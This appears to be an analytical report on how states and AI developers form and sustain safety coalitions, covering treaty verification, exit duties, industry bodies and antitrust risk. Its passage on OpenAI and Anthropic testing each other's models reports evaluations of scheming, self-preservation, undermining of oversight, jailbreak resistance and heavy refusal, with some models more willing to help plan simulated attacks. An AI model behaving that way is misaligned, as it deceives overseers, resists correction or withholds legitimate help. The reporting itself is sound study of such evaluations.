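States might be able to detect cheating on an agreement through the AI chips it covers. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss adding to AI chips a secure processor that could prove to other states how the chips were used, or block forbidden uses. They also modelled whether either of two powers would gain by secretly breaking such an agreement.

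If W is the value of winning an AI race, D is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and p is the chance that the power that cheats first wins if there is no catastrophe, the agreement is stable when

W × (1 − D) × p < 1

The 1 on the right is the value of keeping the agreement. With W at 1.5 and D at 10%, cheating is worthwhile only if p is above 0.74. Aarne and Petrie think fast detection would make such good odds very unlikely.

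The result depends mostly on W. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise between a value near 1, for states that care little for anything beyond what they already have, and a value between 2 and 10, for states that value every extra resource equally. If W is 2, the threshold falls to 0.56. The 10% risk of catastrophe draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer gave at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie assumed that the risk would be higher without international coordination.

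The paper also treats losing the race as no better than a catastrophe, which it admits is unrealistic. If losing were worth 0.3, the threshold would be 0.68. A mistake in the paper works in the other direction. It says that cooperation is stable whatever the odds of winning if the risk of catastrophe exceeds 1/W, which is 67% here, but by its own inequality the figure should be 1 − 1/W, or 33%.

Chips that block violations might make an agreement less stable than chips that only report them. If one power found a way around the block, it could build a large lead while its rivals were still bound. Reporting lets the others respond quickly, which keeps p closer to one half. But it also leaves everyone with plenty of unrestricted chips, so if the agreement collapsed, the race that followed could be very fast.

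A power that is well ahead may not want to join. If it had an 80% chance of winning outside the agreement, racing would be worth 1.08 to it, compared with 1 for the agreement. The other power would have to offer concessions that made the agreement worth at least 8% more to the leader.

### Audits, deposits and exit duties

Audits can deter cheating without catching every breach. In the example with payoffs of 3, 5 and 1, suppose a developer cheats every year until someone notices. With a discount factor of 0.9, an 11% chance of detection each year is enough to deter it. If the relationship also has a 20% chance of ending each year for other reasons, the chance of detection has to be about 39%. Auditors can check payments and staff time from ordinary records, but they need access to a developer's internal research to find out whether it has held back its best results.

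The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, allows up to 20 special inspections a year in each country, with access to a suspected site within 24 hours. But every member of the governing council must consent to an inspection, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. This veto is less serious because each would also use its own intelligence services, and the draft promises whistleblowers protection and asylum.

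Staged exchange reduces what a member can gain by cheating. Suppose two developers swap archives of incidents. Each archive is worth $10 million to the other developer, and handing it over costs its owner $6 million in lost advantage. In a single swap, a developer that sends nothing saves $6 million. If they split the archives into ten equal parts, a developer that withholds one part saves only $0.6 million, and it forgoes a net gain of $0.4 million on each later part if the exchange then stops. Cheating becomes tempting again near the end, so the swap works best if another is due to follow. This method doesn't suit a single, indivisible insight.

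States could also build an agreement in stages. Scher and colleagues describe a possible route that starts with joint declarations, moves to yearly confidential reports, and ends with verified limits on AI training.

Members can also put down a deposit that they lose if they break the rules. If a breach gains a member $20 million and auditors catch one breach in four, the deposit has to be at least $80 million to deter the breach. No member could afford a deposit that matched the value of a decisive lead. Giving forfeited deposits to the other members would remove their reason to forgive a breach, but it would also reward false accusations, so an independent body would have to judge each case.

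A notice period gives the remaining members time to prepare or to negotiate. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice, and the Outer Space Treaty requires a year. The withdrawal article proposed by Scher and colleagues also requires a year's notice, and lets a state leave only if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests in danger. During that year, the state would have to give up its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable. The other parties could still sabotage or attack its facilities later if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

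Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these exit duties go beyond anything they could readily find in earlier treaties. A state that leaves in order to race has an obvious reason to ignore these duties. They note that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. They therefore mention stronger options, such as letting each power shut down the other's chips remotely, or placing important data centres in third countries that could seize them. Under the second option, a state that left could lose its data centres, much like a deposit.

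Heavy exit duties can also discourage states from joining. Suppose a state values membership at $4 billion and sees a 10% chance of one day having to leave. If leaving would mean scrapping $50 billion of chips, the expected cost is $5 billion, and the state stays out. A coalition that only shares research could ask much less of a departing member. The member might have to finish the projects it had promised to pay for and keep confidential material secret.

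### Three laboratories and the members that left

The United States helped design the ITER fusion reactor during the 1990s, but Congress ended its participation near the end of the decade, mainly because of the cost. The reactor was going to cost about $10 billion, and Congress had already cut the fusion budget sharply. Some American physicists also doubted that it would perform as planned. Europe, Japan and Russia continued and produced a smaller design at about half the cost.

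The United States rejoined ITER in 2003. The lower price had removed much of the objection, and a new administration's interest in future energy sources also helped. The United States remained a member, but for 2008 Congress approved only about $11 million of the $160 million that the administration had requested for the project.

Spain joined CERN in 1961 and left at the end of the decade, also mainly because of cost. The dues took up a lot of its small research budget, and few Spanish physicists used the laboratory. Spain rejoined in 1983, when it had more money for science. By then it was also a democracy seeking closer ties with the rest of Europe, so politics probably played a larger part in its return than in its exit.

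CERN has since found another way to deal with a member that can't pay, which is to waive its contribution. It has done this for Ukraine several times since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, most recently for 2026.

The departures from the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research after 2022 were mostly political. The institute is in Russia, which invaded another member. The Czech education minister decided to end cooperation eight days after the invasion began. *Czech Republic withdraws from the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research* (vyzkumne-infrastruktury.cz, 2022) called the scientific benefits of membership "unquestionable" but said that staying would help legitimise the Russian government. Sanctions would also have severely limited the work.

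Ukraine's government approved its withdrawal from the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in September 2022. According to Ukrinform's *Ukraine withdraws from JINR headquartered in Russia* (2022), Ukrainian scientists had condemned the passivity of the institute's representatives towards the invasion. The University of Białystok reported that Poland's deputy education minister announced his country's withdrawal as part of a wider break with Russian science. Moldova has also left, but its reasons are less clear.

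A notice period can keep a state formally bound for months, but it can't make the state's scientists keep working. The Czech withdrawal became final only at the end of 2022, but the practical break came much sooner. Radio Prague International's *Czech-Russian nuclear research terminated after over 60 years* reported steps to suspend the country's fees and a request that all 25 Czech experts at the institute leave. Many joint projects were likely to remain unfinished.

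Slovakia suspended its participation instead of leaving, which makes it easier to return. Krzysztof Rusek, a Polish physicist who had sat on the institute's Scientific Council, told Research Professional News that a country that withdrew would find it very hard to rejoin. None of the four that left has come back. But Spain stayed out of CERN for about 14 years, so it's too early to conclude that political exits last longer than those over cost. Political exits are harder to prevent with money, though. A lower fee might have kept Spain in CERN, but it wouldn't have answered the Czech objection to working with the Russian state.

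The institute survived. According to Hryn'ova (2026), in *Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe*, it still has fifteen member states, although two are suspended, and Russia pays more than 80% of its budget. JINR (2026) reported that the institute's governing committee set up a group in March 2026 to propose changes to its charter. Because Russia pays so much of the budget, the other members could leave without endangering the institute, but threatening to leave also gave them little influence over it.

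Hryn'ova also accuses the institute of something close to using shared material against its source. Its charter allows only peaceful uses of its research, but she argues that it has trained specialists and developed technology for Russia's arms industry, including companies in the same city that make missiles used against Ukraine. She found that at least 80 of its 212 Russian partner organisations were under sanctions by one or more governments. She makes a good case, using research plans and other public documents, that the institute has close ties to arms makers. Showing that a particular result from the joint research was used in a particular weapon is much harder, and a former member trying to prove misuse of shared AI research would face the same difficulty.

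## Coalitions among AI developers

AI developers have been forming joint bodies since 2016. These bodies mostly pool information, staff time and fairly small sums of money, and none runs a shared laboratory like the one CERN's members fund. A company can therefore leave without losing much that it has already paid for.

| Coalition | Members | Main contributions | What members share |
|---|---|---|---|
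| Partnership on AI (2016) | Over 100 companies, charities, universities and other bodies | Company money, staff time | Public guidance and reports |
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Six developers by mid-2024 | Fees, staff time, research grants | Public reports, confidential warnings |
| OpenAI–Anthropic tests (2025) | Two | Access to models, testers' time | Published results |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as founders | Not settled | Standards for tests, incident reports and auditors |
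| White House accord (2026) | Six companies | Internal controls, an external auditor | Little beyond regular meetings |

### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016 to study AI's effects on society and agree on good practice. Apple joined a few months later, and charities, universities and news organisations also belong. Companies supply much of its money. Nearly all its results are public, including guidance on releasing large models safely and a database of AI incidents, which a separate non-profit later took over.

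A company that leaves a coalition can still read the work the coalition publishes. It loses its say in the guidance and any reputational benefit of being listed as a member, so staying makes sense only while those are worth more than what it contributes.

The search company Baidu became the Partnership on AI's first Chinese member in October 2018. Wired reported in June 2020 that it had left, at a time of growing tension between the United States and China. It isn't clear how much politics mattered compared with the cost of membership. Baidu kept its access to the partnership's published work, and the other members carried on without it, much as the delta assumption predicts. Its departure left the partnership without a large Chinese developer and removed a channel of communication that American companies could not easily replace.

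Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. It wrote that civil society's role was shrinking and that it had not seen the partnership change member companies' attitudes. This is one departing member's judgement, and guidance can influence companies in ways that a charity wouldn't notice. Still, although the partnership has clearly lasted as an organisation, there is much less evidence that it has lowered any risk.

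### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Only companies that develop frontier models can be members. No member is publicly known to have left. The forum publishes technical reports that anyone can use, on subjects such as how to test models for dangerous abilities.

In October 2023 the founders and several philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million for independent researchers. If the four companies had paid all $10 million in equal shares, each would have paid $2.5 million. By comparison, the chipmakers in SEMATECH together paid around $100 million a year. The free-riding models predict a small fund for research that everyone can read. But the fund would also be small if the companies simply preferred to spend their safety budgets on their own staff,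 so its size doesn't settle which explanation is right.

The forum's other main project produces a club good. In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in frontier models, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate the models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The reports are confidential, so outsiders don't receive them.

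Confidentiality gives members a reason to stay, but they may still lack a reason to contribute. Suppose each of the six members has one report a year to send. Sending it lowers the sender's payoff by 1, because of embarrassment and the risk of a leak, and raises the payoff of each of the other five by 0.4.

| What a member does | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Stays and sends its report | 5 × 0.4 − 1 = 1 |
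| Leaves | 0 |
| Stays and sends nothing | 5 × 0.4 = 2 |

The agreement is internally stable, since no member gains by leaving, but a member still gains by staying and withholding its reports. The other members could expel a company that sends nothing, and this threat is fairly believable because they would lose no reports by carrying it out. With a discount factor of 0.9, an 11% chance of being caught each year would be enough to deter a member from withholding. But the others would find it hard to tell whether a company that sends nothing is withholding reports or had nothing to report that year.

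A company that discovers a flaw affecting everybody's models may report it so that rivals fix it before an accident damages the whole industry. It has much less reason to report an embarrassing failure that only its own model could produce.

Outsiders can't count the reports or judge their quality, so they can't tell what the agreement has achieved. The signatories did not include xAI or any Chinese developer. Because thieves look for the worst-guarded model, those absences could matter more than the number of members when developers share information about thieves.

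### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual external safeguards switched off. They published the results on 27 August.

| | Anthropic tested OpenAI's models | OpenAI tested Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
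| Behaviour examined | Flattery, help with misuse, self-preservation, undermining of oversight | Priority between conflicting instructions, resistance to jailbreaks, invented facts, scheming |
| Better results | o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better in most of the tests | The Claude models handled conflicting instructions well |
| Worse results | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse, including planning attacks | They resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini |

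A single score can mislead. In tests of whether models invent facts, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, so they made fewer errors than OpenAI's models but were also less useful.

The exchange was easy to sustain because neither company showed the other its training methods or its models' internal parameters. Each had the other's results while writing up its own, which gave both a reason to be fair. Such tests are still hard to make fair, because a company knows best how to get good behaviour out of its own models and has usually designed its tests around those models' weaknesses.

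At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but said it would keep access open for safety tests. The two companies were therefore able, at least once, to keep a commercial dispute separate from their exchange on safety.

Researchers on both sides said they would like to do more such work, but there is no public sign of a second exchange of the same kind. Repetition matters because models change quickly. OpenAI had released GPT-5 on 7 August, so the published results described models it was already replacing. Repetition also matters because neither side in a single exchange can threaten to end a valuable relationship.

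Mutual testing takes more work as a group grows. Six developers that all tested one another's models would need to run 30 tests for each generation of models, while a trusted evaluator shared by all six would need to run six.

### The planned Standards Authority

A common body could supply that evaluator, or at least the rules for choosing one. Demis Hassabis, now chair of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in July 2026. According to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing such a body before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for coordination.

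The companies first wanted federal oversight. According to 李, who relays later reporting by The Information, the White House considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an executive order. The effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Gold (2026) reported in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Zuckerberg had advised President Trump against the idea. The White House then told the three companies to agree among themselves before the government went further.

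Their working group has discussed candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. They include Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet approached all of them.

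Under the plan that 李 describes, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI would:

- support outside testing of models before their release
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- specify how developers should carry out safety promises they have already made
- accredit independent auditors.

Its founders had not agreed on whether it should also test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, already does some testing, but some members of the working group doubt that it has the resources for increasingly complex tests. Testing by both bodies would help if they found different flaws, but if they ran the same tests, developers would pay twice for much the same information.

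The scope is just as unsettled, because "frontier model" has no agreed definition and the authority would write the criteria for which models need assessment. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, are not expected to be in the first round, but the standards could apply to them once their models are capable enough. The founders had not settled the membership rules either.

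The authority is probably still a plan. Neither the companies nor a major news organisation appears to have confirmed its launch by early December 2026, although one aggregator site says it has opened. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reviewed the eleven weeks since Amodei's essay and found "no new laws, no real enforcement".

The three founders might well be enough to start it. They would be among the largest users of common tests, and three parties can agree more easily than twelve. But three members alone would leave much of the risk in place. If only three of the five developers in the earlier example each cut their yearly risk from 2% to 0.5%, the total falls from 9.6% to 5.4%, and the two outsiders account for nearly three quarters of what remains.

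The authority would also lack most of what makes American brokerage firms join and obey FINRA, their regulator. Stan reports that the founders based the plan on FINRA and have not set out any enforcement powers. A brokerage that deals with the public must belong to such a body by law. FINRA can fine or expel it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA. A developer that disliked a finding by the Standards Authority could simply resign. Unless customers, insurers or governments required the authority's certificate, the developer would face only some bad publicity for resigning.

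The founders seem to recognize that a voluntary scheme has limits. On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay that called on Congress to consider mandatory risk assessments, audits and a 60- to 90-day wait before a developer uses a new model to build the next one. He wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", according to Ya Libnan. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with developers proving their safeguards before each new step.

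### The White House accord and other long lists

Meta and Nvidia signed the voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, along with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's SpaceX. They were probably willing to sign because the accord doesn't make a company accept a standard written by a rival. Barrett's treaty models also suggest that agreements that require little of their members attract wide membership.

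The accord's clause on regular meetings could make it more useful than a list of separate promises. Companies that expect to meet again have more to lose by misleading one another, and meetings can build the trust that a stag hunt requires. On 3 December, government officials and the signatories discussed how to implement the accord. Reuters reported that each company would aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by 31 January 2027. By the end of 2026, each was also to announce a process for checking that its models don't enter computer systems in unexpected ways.

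The same meeting dealt with Anthropic's recent safety disclosure that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind some new encryption standards. Experts said the attack would need impractical amounts of computing power, but cryptographers were worried enough to form an emergency review group. The officials and companies repeated the government's view that such discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. This is some evidence that the meetings can handle shared problems, though Anthropic had already made the discovery public.

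Public deadlines make one kind of defection easy to see, because anyone can check whether a company has named an auditor by 31 December. They reveal much less about the auditor's work or how strict a company's "minimum internal standards" are. The accord also lacks the common limit on capability research that slowed the race in Gan's model.

The Open Secure AI Alliance has many more members than the accord. A large membership can help spread a method once somebody has developed it, since a tool protects only the systems whose owners use it. But the number of members reveals little about who pays for the development. An alliance of this size would be more convincing if each member had to make a contribution that others could check, such as assigning a set number of engineers to shared security tools.

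The Dumfries House Principles for AI require even less of companies than earlier promises did. King Charles III presented them at a reception in London on 4 December. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reported that executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon attended. One principle gives developers and deployers "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The principles aren't meant to shape future regulation, and a company can endorse them without contributing any research, so it has almost no reason to leave.

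### Competition law as a cost of membership

Joining any of these groups carries a legal risk for a developer because it has to meet with its rivals. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. Most exchanges about safety are probably lawful, but the risk varies considerably with the subject.

| Exchange between rivals | Likely legal risk | Reason |
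|---|---|---|
| Reports of attacks and security flaws | Low | They have little to do with prices or output |
| Test methods and results | Low | They can improve every product |
| Joint research | Low to moderate | It may replace research that the rivals would have done separately |
| Release dates and product plans | High | Rivals can use them to avoid competing |
| Limits on capabilities | High | They restrict what customers can buy |
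| Refusing to deal with outsiders | Moderate to high | It can work as a boycott |

Carmakers have twice got into trouble over research with a public purpose. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the large American manufacturers, which had been sharing patents on pollution controls since the 1950s. It accused them of using the arrangement to avoid competing to develop and install the controls. The companies settled without admitting this. The alleged effect matches d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, in which rivals that plan research together do less of it when spillovers (the benefits one firm's research gives the others) are low.

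In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. But it accepted other parts of their cooperation, including a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid and talks about the fluid's quality. AI developers could draw a similar line between agreeing how to measure a risk and agreeing how far to reduce it. Daimler also took part but escaped a fine by revealing the cartel to the Commission. Members of an unlawful coalition therefore have an additional reason to defect, because the first to confess may avoid a fine.

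A good motive is a weak defence under US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that stopped engineers from competing on price, although their professional society argued that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The court would not accept an argument that competition is itself harmful, and an agreement to slow AI because racing is dangerous would rest on a fairly similar argument. Informal approval from officials doesn't help much either. In 1940 the court rejected oil companies' defence that the government had known about and encouraged their price-fixing.

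Even a small chance of losing an antitrust lawsuit can keep a developer out of a coalition. Courts normally triple the damages in these cases, and the winner can collect the whole award from any one member. Suppose membership is worth $20 million a year to a developer but brings a 2% yearly chance of losing a case over $400 million of harm to customers. A developer that fears having to pay the whole award would put its expected cost at $24 million a year and stay out. Without the tripling, the expected cost would be $8 million and it would join. A larger coalition may also do more harm to customers if a court finds it unlawful, which raises the amount each member might owe.

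The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress first passed in 1984, limits liability in antitrust suits over some joint research to actual damages instead of triple damages. To qualify, the partners have to notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing their agreement. The act also requires courts to weigh the benefits of the project against any harm to competition.

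The act would suit a joint programme to develop safety tests. It does not protect exchanges of prices or sales figures that the project doesn't need, nor, in general, agreements that restrict a member's other research. A promise by each developer to train fewer or weaker models would probably fall outside it.

A 2004 amendment extended antitrust protection to standards bodies whose procedures are open and balanced and include a right of appeal, but not to the companies that take part in them. A Standards Authority controlled by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might not qualify, and even if it did, the three companies could still face triple damages for what they agreed there. FINRA is in a stronger position because the Supreme Court has held that close federal supervision can displace antitrust law in the securities industry. The authority's founders gave up their best chance of the same protection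 when they gave up federal oversight.

### A waiver, or no waiver?

Amodei's first essay said that government officials would not have to attend companies' discussions but should at least enable them and "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not think developers needed to wait for an antitrust exemption, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

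Altman and Amodei could both be right about different activities. Altman was talking about starting work that would increase public confidence in developers' safety. A company can let in outside evaluators or publish its test methods without making an agreement with a rival. Amodei also wanted companies to coordinate on the pace of development, which carries a much greater legal risk.

An antitrust waiver from the White House alone might not achieve much. The Justice Department can tell companies that it doesn't intend to challenge a project, but customers can still sue. Protection against private lawsuits generally has to come from a statute. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence, and the government used it during COVID-19 to coordinate medical supplies. But the Act requires officials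 to oversee the meetings, while Amodei thought officials could stay away.

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies agreed to slow development, mainly on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly responded to Amodei's essay. They also argue that a slowdown makes subscriptions less valuable.

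The plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to slow down together, but not to a company slowing down by itself. Their complaint accuses the companies of a "shortcut" that replaces individual accountability with collective restraint, as quoted in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). By that reasoning, Anthropic did nothing wrong when it delayed the initial training of its next model for six weeks, which Amodei disclosed in November. The plaintiffs would have grounds to object if OpenAI had promised a matching delay in return.

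A central question is whether there was an agreement. Four executives can say publicly that slower progress would be good without promising one another anything, and American courts usually require more than similar behaviour before inferring a conspiracy. The plaintiffs say coordination began earlier, and cite the July statement in which employees of several developers described the pressure not to slow down unilaterally. This seems to be weak evidence of a secret deal, since the employees made the statement publicly and asked for government support. Private messages between the companies, if any exist, would matter much more.

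SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the joint case and rely on arbitration, a private process outside the courts. The plaintiffs were opposing this, Koenig (2026) reported on 27 October in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*. By 16 November the judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. That decision concerned who would be in the case and did not establish that an agreement existed or that the companies had broken the law.

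The suit is about slowing down development, so a victory for the plaintiffs would not make it unlawful to share safety tests. It could still discourage sharing, because a company's lawyers may prefer to keep its researchers away from rivals altogether rather than monitor what they discuss. A coalition that combined research with talks about the pace of development would also expose the research to the same claim, which is a good reason to keep the two in separate agreements.

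### Do these bodies protect incumbents?

Smaller developers fear rules that would slow everyone except the leading companies. Aidan Gomez of Cohere called the large American companies a cartel, and some consumer groups have made a similar charge. Gomez doesn't seem to object to common standards themselves. Cohere signed the Paris call, an international declaration on AI safety, as did OpenAI and Anthropic, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

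The economic argument is that safety checks have fixed costs. Suppose the required tests and audits cost $20 million a year for each family of models. A developer with sales of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of its sales on them, while one with sales of $100 million would spend 20%. The larger company might support the requirement even if the tests did nothing for safety. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, made this argument against Amodei's proposed law, which he called "regulatory capture". He added that the costs would be too high for the many small, specialised models that businesses build.

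The Standards Authority plan partly addresses this charge because it would apply only to frontier models. A company that makes a small model for reading invoices would not have to pay to test whether the model could help build a weapon. Advocates of wider rules reply to Sacks that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. To address the problem of a private club, Amodei proposes a law that would bind all frontier developers, including his own company, and let the government block training or releases.

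A threshold still leaves the conflict of interest in place. The founders' body would decide which models count as frontier models, and a rival would reach the threshold just as it became a serious competitor. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear this, particularly for developers of open models.

Companies have captured standards bodies in this way before. In 1980 an American fire safety association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring in its code, which many states adopted as law. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that their conduct was not exempt from antitrust law.

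Giving outsiders votes would make this kind of capture harder, but it could also weaken the standards. Suppose the three founders each want ten tests before a release, and four smaller developers each want four because they can't afford more. With one vote each, the smaller developers would win and everyone would run four tests. The founders could instead pay for the other six tests at the smaller companies. In the $20 million example, if every test costs the same, this would take $12 million a year for each small developer, or $48 million in total. Transfers of this kind keep coalitions together, and this one would also make it much harder to accuse the founders of wanting to burden their rivals.

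## Coalitions among states

Governments have several reasons to hold back from cooperating on AI safety, including military secrets, loyalty to domestic companies and disagreement over whether AI needs international rules. Unlike developers, they don't risk an antitrust suit by cooperating. Since 2023 they have issued many joint statements but funded comparatively little joint research.

| Arrangement | What it produces | Money for new research | United States | China |
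|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute network (2024) | Joint tests, guidance | Mostly members' own staff time | Member | Not a member |
| Alignment Project (2025) | Research grants | About £27 million | No government money | No government money |
| International AI Safety Report (2025 and 2026) | Reviews of existing research | None | Backed only the first | Backed both |
| Singapore Consensus (2025) | A list of research priorities | None | Researchers took part | Researchers took part |
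| US–China dialogue (2026) | Talks, a planned incident channel | None known | Party | Party |
| Paris call (2026) | Promises by states and companies | None stated | Did not sign | Did not sign |

### A network that tests together

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union linked their institutes or equivalent offices in an international network. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

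Members have run three joint testing exercises:

| Exercise | Leaders | What they tested | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | One model on maths, reading and questions in 14 languages | Co-leader |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Whether two models followed safety rules in ten languages | Not among the named participants |
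| July 2025 | United Kingdom, Singapore, Japan | AI agents, on data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity | Not among the named participants |

The first exercise tested whether the institutes would get the same results, using public test questions and Llama-3.1 405B, a model anyone could download. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) acknowledges that two of the three tests were probably too easy to tell good models apart. On school maths problems, Singapore's team first scored the model at 89.9% and the American team at 96.4%. The teams compared their code and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted final answers differently. After corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

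The gap between scores on a reading test was harder to close because no team had made a mistake. The American team spent more time refining its instructions to the model and got a score of 82.7, compared with 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for the United Kingdom. If governments had agreed to restrict any model that scored above 80, the model would have exceeded the limit only in the American test. A common threshold is therefore little use until testers agree on how much effort to put into getting the best performance from a model.

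The second exercise covered ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The models' safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and an AI grader was not always a reliable substitute for a human one. The members could hardly have done this work as well separately. An institute in London can buy a Swahili translation, but a Kenyan team is more likely to notice that a translated question no longer makes sense.

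The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) explains that a test can miss new risks if it checks only the final answer and not how the agent reached it. The participants again aimed to improve their testing methods, so they did not rank models.

The American absence from the joint tests began soon after the Trump administration took office in January 2025. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists all the other members as leaders or participants in the second exercise. American staff might have helped informally, or their institute might have been short of people. But the United States, which has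 the most frontier developers of any member, stayed in the network and went from leading the joint tests to not being listed in them.

### From safety to measurement

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The UK government described the change as a renewed focus on the science of measuring AI. The American and British institutes had dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year.

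A government that rejects international safety rules can still want accurate tests. Agreeing on how to measure a model doesn't commit anyone to a view of how much risk is acceptable. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, took a similar position in November 2026, calling for more exchange between countries on assessing risks and saying that states could monitor models in different ways.

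Measurement is also easier to sustain because members who want comparable results have to use the common method. Suppose that switching to a shared test protocol costs each of ten institutes £1 million a year, and that each gains £0.2 million a year from every other institute whose results it can then compare directly with its own. If all ten take part, each comes out £0.8 million ahead and would lose that by leaving, whereas a developer in the earlier ten-developer game gained by leaving. The protocol would also survive some departures, since each remaining institute still gains if at least seven use it.

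Writing the protocol and organising the tests remain public goods, and a few members do much of this work. Singapore and the United Kingdom helped lead all three exercises.

The network has formally kept all ten members. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) still lists them after their meeting in Seoul in July 2026. But this is hard to attribute to the new name, because the United States stayed a member for most of 2025 under the old one, and membership appears to require very little. A country that no longer wants to take part can stop sending staff, which attracts less attention than a formal exit.

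The network's first best-practice document, which the members completed around the time of the Seoul meeting, is better evidence of continued American involvement. It builds on guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that houses the American institute. The guidance was already public, so the United States gave up little by letting others use it, and it got other countries to work from an American text.

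*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, addresses the problems the first exercise had exposed 20 months earlier. It advises evaluators always to score answers by the same criteria. How strictly they should standardise the instructions depends on the purpose of the evaluation, because a prompt that suits one model may make another look weaker than it is. Evaluators who adjust a test as they go should record each change and its effect on the results.

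Because of its narrower aim, the document covers only automated tests that use existing questions, mostly to measure what a model can do. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and how to interpret the results. Someone worried about a model that deceives its developers, or helps an amateur make a weapon, would want most of what is missing.

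The document's gap on agents may partly reflect the order of the work. Automated tests are a sensible place to start because new evaluators usually run them first, and the members plan to turn to agents next. They had also tested agents together before the network changed its name, so the gap doesn't mean that they have given up the subject. The new name may have helped the network avoid a political argument but slowed its work on the most serious risks, though nobody can say how much faster it would have moved with "safety" in its name.

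### What an institute can pass on

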